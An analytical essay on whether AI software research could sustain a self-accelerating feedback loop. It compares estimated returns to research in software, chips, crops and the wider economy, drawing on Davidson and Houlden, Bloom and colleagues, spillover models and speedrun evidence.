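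Eth and Davidson cite hardware as evidence that one doubling of research could double software several times. They say r has been even higher for hardware, at about 7 over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both figures may be somewhat too high.

This comparison is effective against the objection that such high returns never occur. It provides little evidence of where software falls within the range, because chips have the highest r of any sector in the economists' estimates. A comparison with crops could make the same range look absurdly optimistic.

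Eth and Davidson compare the right pair of numbers. Research equipment grew in both cases, so the historical r for chips corresponds to the range of 1 to 4. The range of 0.5 to 2 assumes fixed equipment, so none of the sector estimates corresponds to it.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden needed a central value for their simulations. They started from the estimate for image recognition, where they considered the data best, and made five adjustments.

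| Adjustment | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | about × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

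The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labour. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as that improvement. They settle on 2 doublings of the number of copies, where small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5.

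Some methods applied after the main training let AI think faster, which could help research a great deal, but improvements to an already trained model may soon run out. The forecasters' factor of 1.45 for these methods is a judgement about how the two effects balance.

The next two adjustments concern fixed hardware. With no new chips, researchers can't keep increasing the number of experiments of a given size. Davidson and Houlden make only a modest reduction for this, because the experiments they consider most important use about as much computing power as the largest models do. The number of those experiments hasn't grown much even in recent years, because the largest models have grown along with the supply of computing power.

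Davidson and Houlden also note that each increase in hardware let researchers work at a scale where nobody had yet looked for better algorithms. Researchers could make the easy improvements there, then move on to the next scale. To remove this advantage from their estimate, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.

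#### A different kind of r

The result can't be compared directly with the sector estimates, because Davidson and Houlden define r as the return on research labour alone, with computing power for experiments held constant, whereas Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, including equipment. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so r would be twice as high if both grew together, as they did in ordinary sectors. Their central value of 1.2 therefore corresponds to about 2.4 on the economists' definition. By that measure, their estimate implies that software is about half as easy to improve as chips and more than seven times as easy to improve as the American economy.

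#### Where the sectors come in

For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden reason that research has steeper diminishing returns in most fields than in software, so software may become more like the average field over time. Their footnote cites the paper by Bloom and colleagues and a 2013 study in which Béla Nagy and colleagues tested formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies from the passage of time and the amount produced. That study's data concern production, so they apply to research only by analogy.

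Bloom and colleagues do support the claim that most fields have a lower r than software. Of the values of r that follow from their main estimates, only those for chips are above 1.7. But they estimate one β for each sector over the whole period, so their results do not show whether r falls within a field as it matures, or whether we should expect software's r to drift toward the average.

Davidson and Houlden calculate how far r falls without using any of the sectors' values. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of improvement and reaches zero at the effective limit, which they put about ten orders of magnitude away. That means r falls by 1.7/10, or 0.17, per order. Training efficiency improves by an order of magnitude about every two years, which makes three orders by 2030 and a total reduction of 3 × 0.17, or 0.51.

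The distance of ten orders involves a good deal of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden first estimate that a human being learns with about four orders of magnitude less computation than the first AI able to automate AI research would need for its training. They then ask how much human learning could itself improve:

- Judging by how much data AI models need for the best results, people may see far too little of it for the size of their brains. Fixing this could save a factor of between 10 and 100,000.
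- An AI researcher spends only a small part of life learning things relevant to AI research. Concentrating on relevant material could save another factor of at least 3 to 10.

With further gains from better data and better learning algorithms, they arrive at a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

#### How much the last adjustment matters

Davidson and Houlden assume r is distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a third of their central value to three times that value. With a central value of 1.2, the range is 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that r is above 1 is about 58%. If they had kept the central value at 1.7, the chance would have been about 74%, so their expectation that software will come to resemble other fields lowers the probability of accelerating progress by about 16 percentage points.

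In an earlier version of the calculation, Davidson multiplied 0.17 by six, apparently the number of years until 2030, and got a reduction of 1.02. Davidson then cut this to about 0.5, reasoning that methods applied after the main training would soften the decline, but left a placeholder where the explanation should have gone. At one order of magnitude every two years, six years bring only three orders of magnitude, so the later version has the right arithmetic and no longer needs the unexplained cut. Both versions end with a central r of 1.2. Had Davidson kept the full reduction of 1.02, the central r would have been about 0.7 and the chance of acceleration about a third.

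The later version has a smaller inconsistency. Ten orders of magnitude is the distance from the limit when AI takes over AI research, but the calculation treats it as the distance today. Davidson and Houlden add three orders to the distance in another version of their model, which starts before that time. Using 13 orders instead of 10 gives a reduction of 0.39 and an r of 1.3. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about the limit. The same method would give an r of 0.85 at 6 orders and about 1.4 at 16.

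Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the straight line. Based partly on an impression of how returns had diminished in semiconductors, Greenblatt thought there was a good chance that r falls much more sharply close to the limit. If so, r would fall less in the years before AI takes over research, and the reduction of 0.5 would be too large. Davidson replied that nobody knows how far chips are from their limits, but that Greenblatt was probably right if one uses Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Neither had worked out an estimate. Davidson and Houlden say in their paper that the straight line could easily be very wrong in either direction.

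#### What happens in the simulation

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r keeps falling after AI takes over. It drops by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, so progress accelerates until r falls below 1 and then slows. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, the slowdown begins after less than two orders of magnitude of improvement when r starts at 1.2, and after about four when r starts at 1.7. The final adjustment therefore affects how long the acceleration lasts as well as how likely it is.

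Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at its recent overall pace, will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years will. In the version that starts earlier, they omit the last adjustment because the simulation already lowers r as software improves. They start with an r of 1.7 and a more distant limit, which raises the chance of ten years of progress in one from 17% to 32%. The chance of three years hardly changes, because a large initial speed-up can produce that much progress even if the pace then slows.

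They also make an estimate that omits the most speculative step, converting greater capability into extra copies. Counting only how efficiently AI runs, they reduce the initial 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods applied after training. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this shorter calculation leaves out all the downward adjustments in the main one. Applying just the two for fixed hardware would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8, which is below 1 even before any allowance for software becoming more like other fields.

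### Forecasts based on other evidence

According to Davidson and Houlden's review of earlier work, other forecasters have relied less on measured returns to research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue for an explosion lasting anywhere from seconds to years. He wrote before Bloom and colleagues published their estimates, so his economic evidence was more general.

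In the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland instead estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI's help, then how much AI would speed them up. In their median forecast, the step from an AI that codes better than any person to a superintelligent AI researcher takes about eight months. Davidson and Houlden equate that step with roughly six years of recent progress and put the chance of an even faster explosion at about 20%. This method doesn't need r as an input, but estimating how long people would take still requires a judgement about how hard the later discoveries will be.

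Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of improvement, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's simulations it usually lasts for several.

### How sceptics use the same record

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes Davidson's 2021 report and similar work by Erdil and Besiroglu for how they treat returns to all the inputs that an economy can build more of. If doubling these inputs exactly doubles output, growth can be exponential, and if it more than doubles output, growth is explosive. The essay argues that the modelers get explosive growth simply by letting AI replace human labour and assuming that doubling the inputs more than doubles output. It considers what happens if research has diminishing returns, and cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that it does.

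Davidson's models already include diminishing returns to research, so citing diminishing returns doesn't by itself refute the argument. If machines can do everything, doubling their number can double output, because the added machines can do the same work in new places. This alone puts returns at the dividing line between steady and accelerating growth, and any new ideas push them above it, however hard the ideas are to find. To argue that explosive growth won't happen at all, a sceptic needs to identify something essential that the economy can't copy, such as energy, land or a task only people can do. A sceptic could also accept that growth will accelerate but use the economy's high β to argue that it will do so slowly.

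The sceptical argument is much stronger against a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's argument about building more machines doesn't apply in that case, and copying doesn't help the feedback loop because chips are an essential input that can't grow. An explosion then requires r to be above 1, and most sectors in the economists' record are well below that. If software resembles farming or the average of the economy, the loop dies out, so the disagreement is about which sectors software resembles.

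Other sceptics, including the Economic Innovation Group, reject the record instead of relying on it. The Group cites Fort and colleagues' patent data. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, cites a more radical revision by Klüppel and Knott. Using other measures of research productivity, they estimated φ at between 1.02 and 1.24 and λ at −0.10. By these estimates, ideas are getting slightly easier to find, but adding researchers slows progress. They attribute this to faults in how research is organized.

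The usual rule that a software loop accelerates when r (λ/β) is above 1 fails for these numbers, because λ and β are both negative. The loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β, and dividing by a negative β reverses that inequality. The estimates of β run from −0.02 to −0.24. At −0.02, r is 5, but λ is less than β, so the loop would slow down. At −0.24, r is 0.4, but λ is greater than β, so the loop would accelerate.

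The essay concludes that explosive growth from such values is doubtful, partly because AI could make researchers obstruct one another even more. A negative λ is hard to accept as a lasting fact about research, since it implies that any field could speed up by dismissing some of its scientists. If the cause is poor organization, the estimate reflects the institutions in which people have done research, and a developer running thousands of AI researchers might organize them better or worse.

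## What changes when one sector's research helps another's?

Chip designers use software that runs on last year's chips, and plant breeders use laboratory methods that medical researchers developed. The law of motion for a single sector leaves out this help. If the help is strong enough, two sectors that could not sustain accelerating growth alone might do so together. The single-sector threshold of r = 1 would then be too strict for an economy in which AI does research in many fields at once.

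In "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?", Davidson and colleagues model these spillovers as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The sectors include AI software, computer hardware and the general economy. The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and better chips supply more AI researchers to every sector. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than any exponential, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

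### Two sectors that fall short alone

A two-sector version shows where the condition comes from. Give the first sector its usual law of motion, with one extra factor for the second sector's technology:

growth rate of A_1 = θ_1 · A_1^(−β_1) · A_2^s · S_1^λ

The exponent s is the direct spillover. If the second technology improves by 1%, research in the first sector becomes s% more productive. Research effort S_1 may also depend on both technologies, since AI researchers need software and chips. Suppose effort rises by a% when A_1 improves by 1%, and by b% when A_2 does. Growth is steady when the drag from β exactly cancels all the help:

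β_1 · g_1 = λ · a · g_1 + (s + λ · b) · g_2

Dividing by β_1 turns this into g_1 = w_11 · g_1 + w_12 · g_2. The weight w_12 is the amount of growth in sector 1 that one point of growth in sector 2 can sustain, and w_11 is the amount that one point of sector 1's own growth can sustain. For a lone sector whose research effort rises in proportion to its technology, w_11 equals r. The second sector has corresponding weights w_21 and w_22.

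If w_11 and w_22 are both below 1, neither sector can accelerate alone. Together they accelerate if

w_12 · w_21 > (1 − w_11) · (1 − w_22)

The left side is the help that passes from one sector to the other and back. The right side combines the two shortfalls. With more than two sectors, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights exceeds 1. This means that, for some combination of growth rates, every sector receives more support than it needs to maintain its growth rate.

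Suppose software can sustain 0.7 points of its own growth for each point it achieves, and chips can sustain 0.6. A point of chip growth also sustains 0.5 points of software growth, and a point of software growth sustains 0.4 points of chip growth. The product of the shortfalls is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the product of the links is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so growth accelerates. Let software grow by 10% a year and chips by 8%:

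- Software receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 11, when it needs 10.
- Chips receive 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, when they need 8.

Without the links, software would receive only 7 and chips only 4.8, and both would slow down. Halving both links would also stop the acceleration, because their product would fall to 0.05.

One-way links don't lower the threshold. If chips help software but software does nothing for chips, the product on the left is zero, no matter how much chips help. Progress in chips then slows at its own rate, and progress in software eventually slows with it.

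### How much automation is enough?

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, lists the inputs needed to apply the condition to a whole economy: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. The estimates of returns come from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, while the automation shares are hypothetical.

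Their best-known result is that growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. A simplified version of the economy shows how so small a share could be enough. Let AI labour be the product of software quality, hardware quality and the amount invested in chips, with chip investment a constant share of output. Let f be the share of tasks in a sector that AI performs, so that 1% more AI labour raises the sector's effective workforce by f%. Then each sector's research responds to AI labour by f times its r, and the condition is a sum:

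f_software · r_software + f_hardware · r_hardware + f_general · r_general / ℓ + f_production > 1

Here ℓ is labour's share of income, about 0.6. The general research term is divided by ℓ because better technology raises output, firms invest part of the gain in machinery, and the machinery raises output again. The whole left side is the further growth in AI labour that follows from 1% growth in AI labour.

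If f is the same everywhere, it must exceed 1 divided by the sum of the other terms. A threshold of 13% implies a sum of about 7.7. Most of that sum comes from Bloom and colleagues' values, and the remainder indicates roughly what r must be for software.

| Where AI does the work | Contribution to the sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | r for transistor density |
| Software research | about 1.2 | What remains of 7.7 |
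| General research | 0.5 | r of 0.32 for the economy, divided by 0.6 |
| Producing goods and services | 1 | Follows from the model |

Because 13% is rounded, the software value could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.5. The simplified sum also differs from the economists' calibration. In the sum, automating hardware research is five times as powerful as automating production, while in their column the ratio is about ten.

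Hardware accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, so the threshold depends mainly on the estimate for chips. The threshold rises to about 18% if the r of 5 is replaced with 2.7, the value for semiconductor TFP using the broad count of research. It falls to 10% if r is 7.2, the value for transistor density using the narrow count. Doubling or halving the software value moves the threshold only between 11% and 14%. If people kept doing all hardware research, AI would have to perform about 37% of the tasks everywhere else.

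Below the threshold, each further step of automation raises growth by more than the last. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate. The simplified equations give a similar result, multiplying growth by 1.4 at 4% automation, 2.4 at 8% and nearly 12 at 12%.

#### Full automation of software research

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Output goes to infinity within six years. In the simplified sum, automating that 5% adds about 0.33, so software needs an r of only 0.67 to bring the total to 1. A modeler who expects software's r to be 0.8 would therefore predict that the loop dies out on fixed hardware, but could still predict explosive growth if other sectors were slightly automated.

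Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to diverge, so passing it doesn't imply a six-year timetable. The contribution from chips also arrives slowly. Suppose research effort on chips doubled overnight and kept growing at its historical 6.8% a year. With an r of 5, transistor density would eventually end up five doublings above its old path, and the threshold condition includes all five regardless of how long they take. But the law of motion with λ = 1 implies that the first half of that gain would take about eight years.

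### Tasks that only people can do

The 13% figure assumes that abundant AI labour in some tasks can make up for scarce human labour in others (economists call this a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks). With 13% of tasks automated, each millionfold increase in AI labour raises the effective workforce sixfold. If people instead had to complete the other 87% of the work at their usual pace, finishing the automated part instantly would speed up a project by only 15%.

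Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the economy is closer to the second case. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks accelerating growth requires automating the vast majority of such "weak links", which delays the large gains.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. When AI labour grows within a fixed set of tasks, each further increase adds less, and growth slows. They reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. This reply does not support the 13% threshold, because the outcome then depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent. The threshold is best read as a result for an economy without bottlenecks, and Jones's objection to applying it to the actual economy seems right.

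### What spillovers do to the sector estimates

The links also affect how to interpret the economists' estimates for single sectors. As with outside research on chips, growing help from other fields makes a sector's r look higher than it is. If that help makes the sector's researchers x% more productive each year, the corrected value with λ = 1 is

r = growth rate of the technology / (yearly fall in research productivity + x)

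If outside advances made chip researchers 3% more productive each year, r for chips would fall from 5.2 to about 3.6. For corn, using the broader count of research, the same correction would lower r from 0.22 to 0.15.

The direction of the bias depends on how the help changes over time. Outside research that contributes the same amount each year raises the level of research productivity without changing its trend, so it doesn't affect β. If the help fades, some of the measured decline in research productivity comes from the loss of help, and the estimate of r is too low. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for semiconductors in a footnote and say they know of no evidence that spillovers were larger at the start of the period than at the end.

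The likely bias differs from sector to sector:

- For chips, r is probably too high, because chip designers benefited from faster computers and better design software, which improved throughout the period.
- For crops, r is probably too high as well, because genetic modification drew on decades of progress in molecular biology.
- For firms, the bias could go either way. Firms learn from one another, which raises r if the learning has grown. But Fort and colleagues suggested that firms now gain less from others' ideas, in which case r is too low.
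- For the American economy, help from one domestic industry to another causes no bias, because the data include both the research and its results. Foreign research can still cause one. According to Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, 30% of the citations in American patents are to foreign patents.

The choice of cases limits the problem somewhat. Bloom and colleagues considered many technologies and dropped those for which they couldn't match the research to the results. Their example, which Erdil and colleagues quote, is the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and they "simply did not know how to construct a research series" covering all of them. The published cases are thus the more self-contained ones. Software depends heavily on progress in hardware, so it would have been hard to include.

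A modeler who adds links between sectors should also correct each sector's r. An r of 5 for chips already includes whatever chip designers gained from better computers. If the model also adds a link from computers to chip design, it counts that gain twice. Using the illustrative 3.6 instead of 5 in the simplified sum raises the automation threshold from 13% to about 16%, so the double counting matters less than the assumption about bottlenecks.

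### How well can economists measure the links?

The links between sectors in the 13% calculation come mostly from the model's structure. If AI labour can do research in every sector, anything that increases AI labour helps every sector, and no one needs to estimate how much chip research has helped software research in the past. This makes the calculation possible with little data, but it also means that the historical record provides little evidence for or against the links.

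Direct spillovers are harder to estimate because technologies and research efforts have mostly grown together. Erdil and colleagues show that this is a serious problem even without spillovers. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy from 1948 to 2014, research effort and TFP have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would. The best fit gives a β of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a λ of 1.3 (standard error 0.8).

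Erdil and colleagues estimate the ratio much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only by assuming that λ is positive. The data don't rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), and they conclude that this series is only weak evidence that measured research affects TFP at all. That doesn't mean research has no effect, since a smooth series can hide a real one. But the data can't separate the two exponents, so they can't be used to estimate a third for spillovers.

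Patents offer better evidence. Liu and Ma traced citations among more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities to map which of 131 technology classes draw on which others. Innovation in two classes might rise together because of a common cause, such as a surge in demand, so they used changes in tax rules that made research cheaper for some sectors than for others. They checked whether the extra innovation in a favoured sector led to more innovation in the sectors that cite it.

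A sector's innovation responded to earlier innovation in the fields it draws on, but not to innovation in the fields that draw on it. Semiconductors and computing were among the most central fields, meaning that their advances spread widely to others.

This is good evidence that spillovers exist and that computing technologies are major sources of them. The one-way pattern is less favourable to an explosion, which requires help to feed back to the field it came from. Two fields can cite each other, so such feedback is possible, but a field that only receives help from semiconductors doesn't provide it. The study also measures patents, whereas a takeoff model requires an estimate of how much a better chip raises the productivity of software research.

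### If only software improved

None of the network's help is available to a software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips. With hardware quality, chip investment and the rest of the economy standing still, every term in the sum except the first disappears:

f_software · r_software > 1

If AI performs all software research, this condition reduces to the single-sector threshold. At 13% automation and an r of 1.2, the left side is only 0.16, so the low automation threshold for the whole economy does not support a forecast of a software-only explosion.

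The spillovers in past data make such a forecast less favourable, because growing computing power for experiments may have driven some of the progress credited to researchers. The error could be large because computing power has grown so quickly. According to Davidson and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, a continuously compounded growth rate of 110%. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a rate of about 119% on the same basis. Suppose a simple estimate puts software's r at 1.2, and each 1% increase in computing power made researchers 0.2% more productive. Computing power would then have added 24 percentage points a year to the growth in researchers' productivity, and r would be 0.95 once the stock of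 chips stopped growing.

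## Is AI software likely to be easier or harder to improve than these sectors?

AI software has recently been easier to improve than crops or the American economy, and harder than chips. When computing counts as a research input, r for software is roughly 1 to 2, compared with 0.32 for the economy and 5.2 for transistor density. But AI researchers have had far more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, r for software would probably be much lower.

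### Counting computing as research

Most estimates of r for software count only people as research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of authors publishing relevant papers for four of its five fields. For chess, it uses the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes to the Stockfish program. Bloom and colleagues instead count all research spending, including equipment. This choice makes a large difference for AI, because researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of training models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

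Cunningham and colleagues also collect recent growth rates for the inputs and the output. A common estimate is that training efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

If only researchers count and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. To include computing, one can weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending. The shares are the right weights if developers divide their budgets so that an extra dollar brings as much progress in either use. With a third of spending on researchers and two thirds on computing,

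growth rate of research effort = ⅓ · ln 2.5 + ⅔ · ln 3.3 = 1.10

and r is ln 3 / 1.10, or 1.0. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of efficiency growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting researchers only | r, counting researchers and computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
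| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Counting computing lowers r by about a sixth here because computing grew only somewhat faster than staff. If staff only doubled each year, r would fall by a third, from 1.6 to 1.1, while r would hardly change if staff tripled. Cunningham and colleagues also settle on an r of about 1, but they warn that developers don't publish how they divide their research spending.

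Bloom and colleagues' own method treats computing differently. It measures research effort as spending divided by a wage, so a developer who gets a faster chip for the same price counts as doing no more research than before. Suppose computing power per dollar rises by 35% a year. A 3.3-fold increase in computing power over a year then costs 2.4 times as much, total research effort grows about 2.5-fold, and r returns to 1.2. This method treats better chips as help from another sector, which raises the measured r. The first method is more useful for a forecast with fixed chips, since it shows how much of the research input would stop growing.

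Both methods leave out academic research, which AI developers use freely. If academic research has grown more slowly than the developers' own, total research effort has grown more slowly than these methods measure, and r is higher than these figures. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

### Experiments that take minutes

A wheat breeder waits a season to see how a new variety performs, and a drug developer may wait years for a clinical trial, but many AI experiments take minutes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants have reduced the training time from 45 minutes to under two, using the same eight graphics chips throughout. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that in a similar project,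 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try about 700 changes in two days.

Faster experiments speed up progress, but they don't by themselves raise r. If every experiment took half as long, research would go twice as fast at every level of technology. In the law of motion, this would double the constant θ and leave β and λ unchanged. A feedback loop with an r of 0.7 would complete each doubling in half the time, but each doubling would still take longer than the one before.

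Experiments would raise r only if they kept getting faster as software improved. Small experiments do, since more efficient software trains a given model sooner. But researchers also need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms increase the effective computing power for experiments and for training the leading model by the same factor. The number of frontier-sized experiments a developer can run therefore stays the same.

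Large experiments are also slow and expensive. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before learning how well a new training method works in a leading model. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect AI agents to find it harder to improve the initial training of models than to improve prompts and tools. Chip engineers face a similar problem, because they can simulate a design quickly but have to manufacture it to be sure it works. Software experiments are therefore clearly faster than those on crops and medicine, but their advantage over chip experiments is much smaller.

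### Copying and combining improvements

A developer can install a better algorithm on every suitable computer at almost no cost, whereas a better chip needs a factory and a better seed has to be grown. But the r of 5.2 for transistor density already excludes manufacturing costs, unlike the 2.7 for semiconductor TFP. Cheap copying is therefore a reason to compare software with transistor density instead of semiconductor TFP, but it is not a reason to expect an r above 5.

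Some software improvements also take effect only when a new model is trained. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions held when they simulated developers using part of each gain to shorten the next training run.

Separate improvements to software can also multiply. If one method halves the computing needed for training and another halves it again, together they reduce it to a quarter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for language models. Multiplying the gains from individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. That is 3.0 doublings instead of 4.4, or about a third fewer.

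Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing. Even if researchers reduce one step's computing to zero, the total only halves, and further progress has to come from the other step.

Even if gains in AI software multiplied perfectly, that would not distinguish software from other sectors. Gains from better seeds and better fertilizer also multiply, and Bloom and colleagues treat every idea in every sector as a percentage gain. Multiplication helps explain why technologies can grow exponentially, but it doesn't show how much research each doubling takes.

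### Room to improve

Software may be much further from its limits than crops are. Davidson and Houlden's guess of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude rests largely on possible improvements to the way people learn:

| Possible improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
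| Going beyond the ablest people | 3–10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10 |

The physical constraints include slow signals and connections that can adjust only to their neighbours. Multiplied together, the factors total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. They then add 2 to 6 orders for the gap between human learning and the first AI able to automate AI research.

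The estimate depends on how well these gains combine. If a third of the doublings in the table disappeared, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the total would be about 5 to 13 orders of magnitude instead of 6 to 16. The same fraction may not apply, and the individual factors are themselves guesses. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains this large would far exceed anything on record. Their largest historical example is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

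Software resembles chips in having plenty of room to improve. Transistor counts rose about a millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so chips must have started at least a factor of a million from their limit. By contrast, American crop yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, and a plant can't use more sunlight than falls on its field. A distant limit means r can stay high for longer, but it doesn't make the next improvement easy to find. Parts of the software may also reach their own limits much sooner. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, engineers can at most double its efficiency.

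### Gains that came with larger computers

Researchers made most of AI's software gains while computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency. The total was still below 100-fold when they included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test.

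Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. The most important is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs needed 8 times as much computing as Transformers to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives Transformers a roughly 350-fold advantage.

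A better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold. Counted in doublings, the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain.

These results matter for r because part of the measured progress came from using the Transformer, invented in 2017, on larger computers, where its advantage is greater. That part required no new invention, so attributing all of the progress to research effort gives an estimate of r that is too high for a world in which computing stops growing.

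The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress appears. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same later improvement, mixture of experts. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in trend were off by a quarter. But the experiments didn't test better training data or anything introduced after 2023.

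#### A check at a fixed scale

The speedrun offers a check, because the chips and the target stay the same. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, uses it to measure progress on small models. METR reports a 33-fold speed-up in two years and, by some measures, a 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest a gain of only roughly 20-fold for small training runs over about a decade.

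Much of this difference may come from what each group measured. Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations, while speedrun contestants also save time by using the chips more efficiently. One record came from upgrading a standard software library, which made training 8% faster. Time is the more relevant measure for a feedback loop on fixed chips, because finishing work faster frees the same chips for more research. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that large software gains are possible without larger computers, though contestants can tune their methods to one small model and one target.

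Developers also wouldn't have to return to small models if their stock of chips stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that when progress depends on scale, a new method can add much more capability with a lot of compute than with a little. A developer with a large but fixed stock of chips could therefore gain more from new discoveries than small experiments suggest. However, Gundlach and colleagues warn that these discoveries may look unimpressive in small tests. Finding them could then take a lot of compute.

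Like AI software, chips and crops improved partly because of growing physical inputs. Denser chips needed ever more expensive factories, and crop yields rose partly because farmers used more fertilizer. In each case the historical r includes gains from input growth that might not continue, though AI's computing power has grown exceptionally fast.

### A young field with a few large discoveries

Software might also look easy to improve because the field is young, as medical research did for a time before its productivity fell. In the speedrun, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of people's time until about the nineteenth record, and has cost about $2,500 since. But much of the early ease came from borrowing. METR found that the early contestants mostly imported techniques that others had already developed. An original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a copied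 one.

Since then, the effort needed for an improvement has been surprisingly stable. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. The results suggest a 1% gain consistently took about 16 hours as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. One contributor said better tools and intuition had made the work easier, while fewer ideas remained.

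Taken literally, this means β was close to zero and r was extremely high. But the same records can also imply a low r. Between the nineteenth record and April 2026, cumulative spending on people's time rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, while training became 2.3 times as fast. That is 1.2 doublings of speed for 2.3 doublings of cumulative research, or an r of about 0.5.

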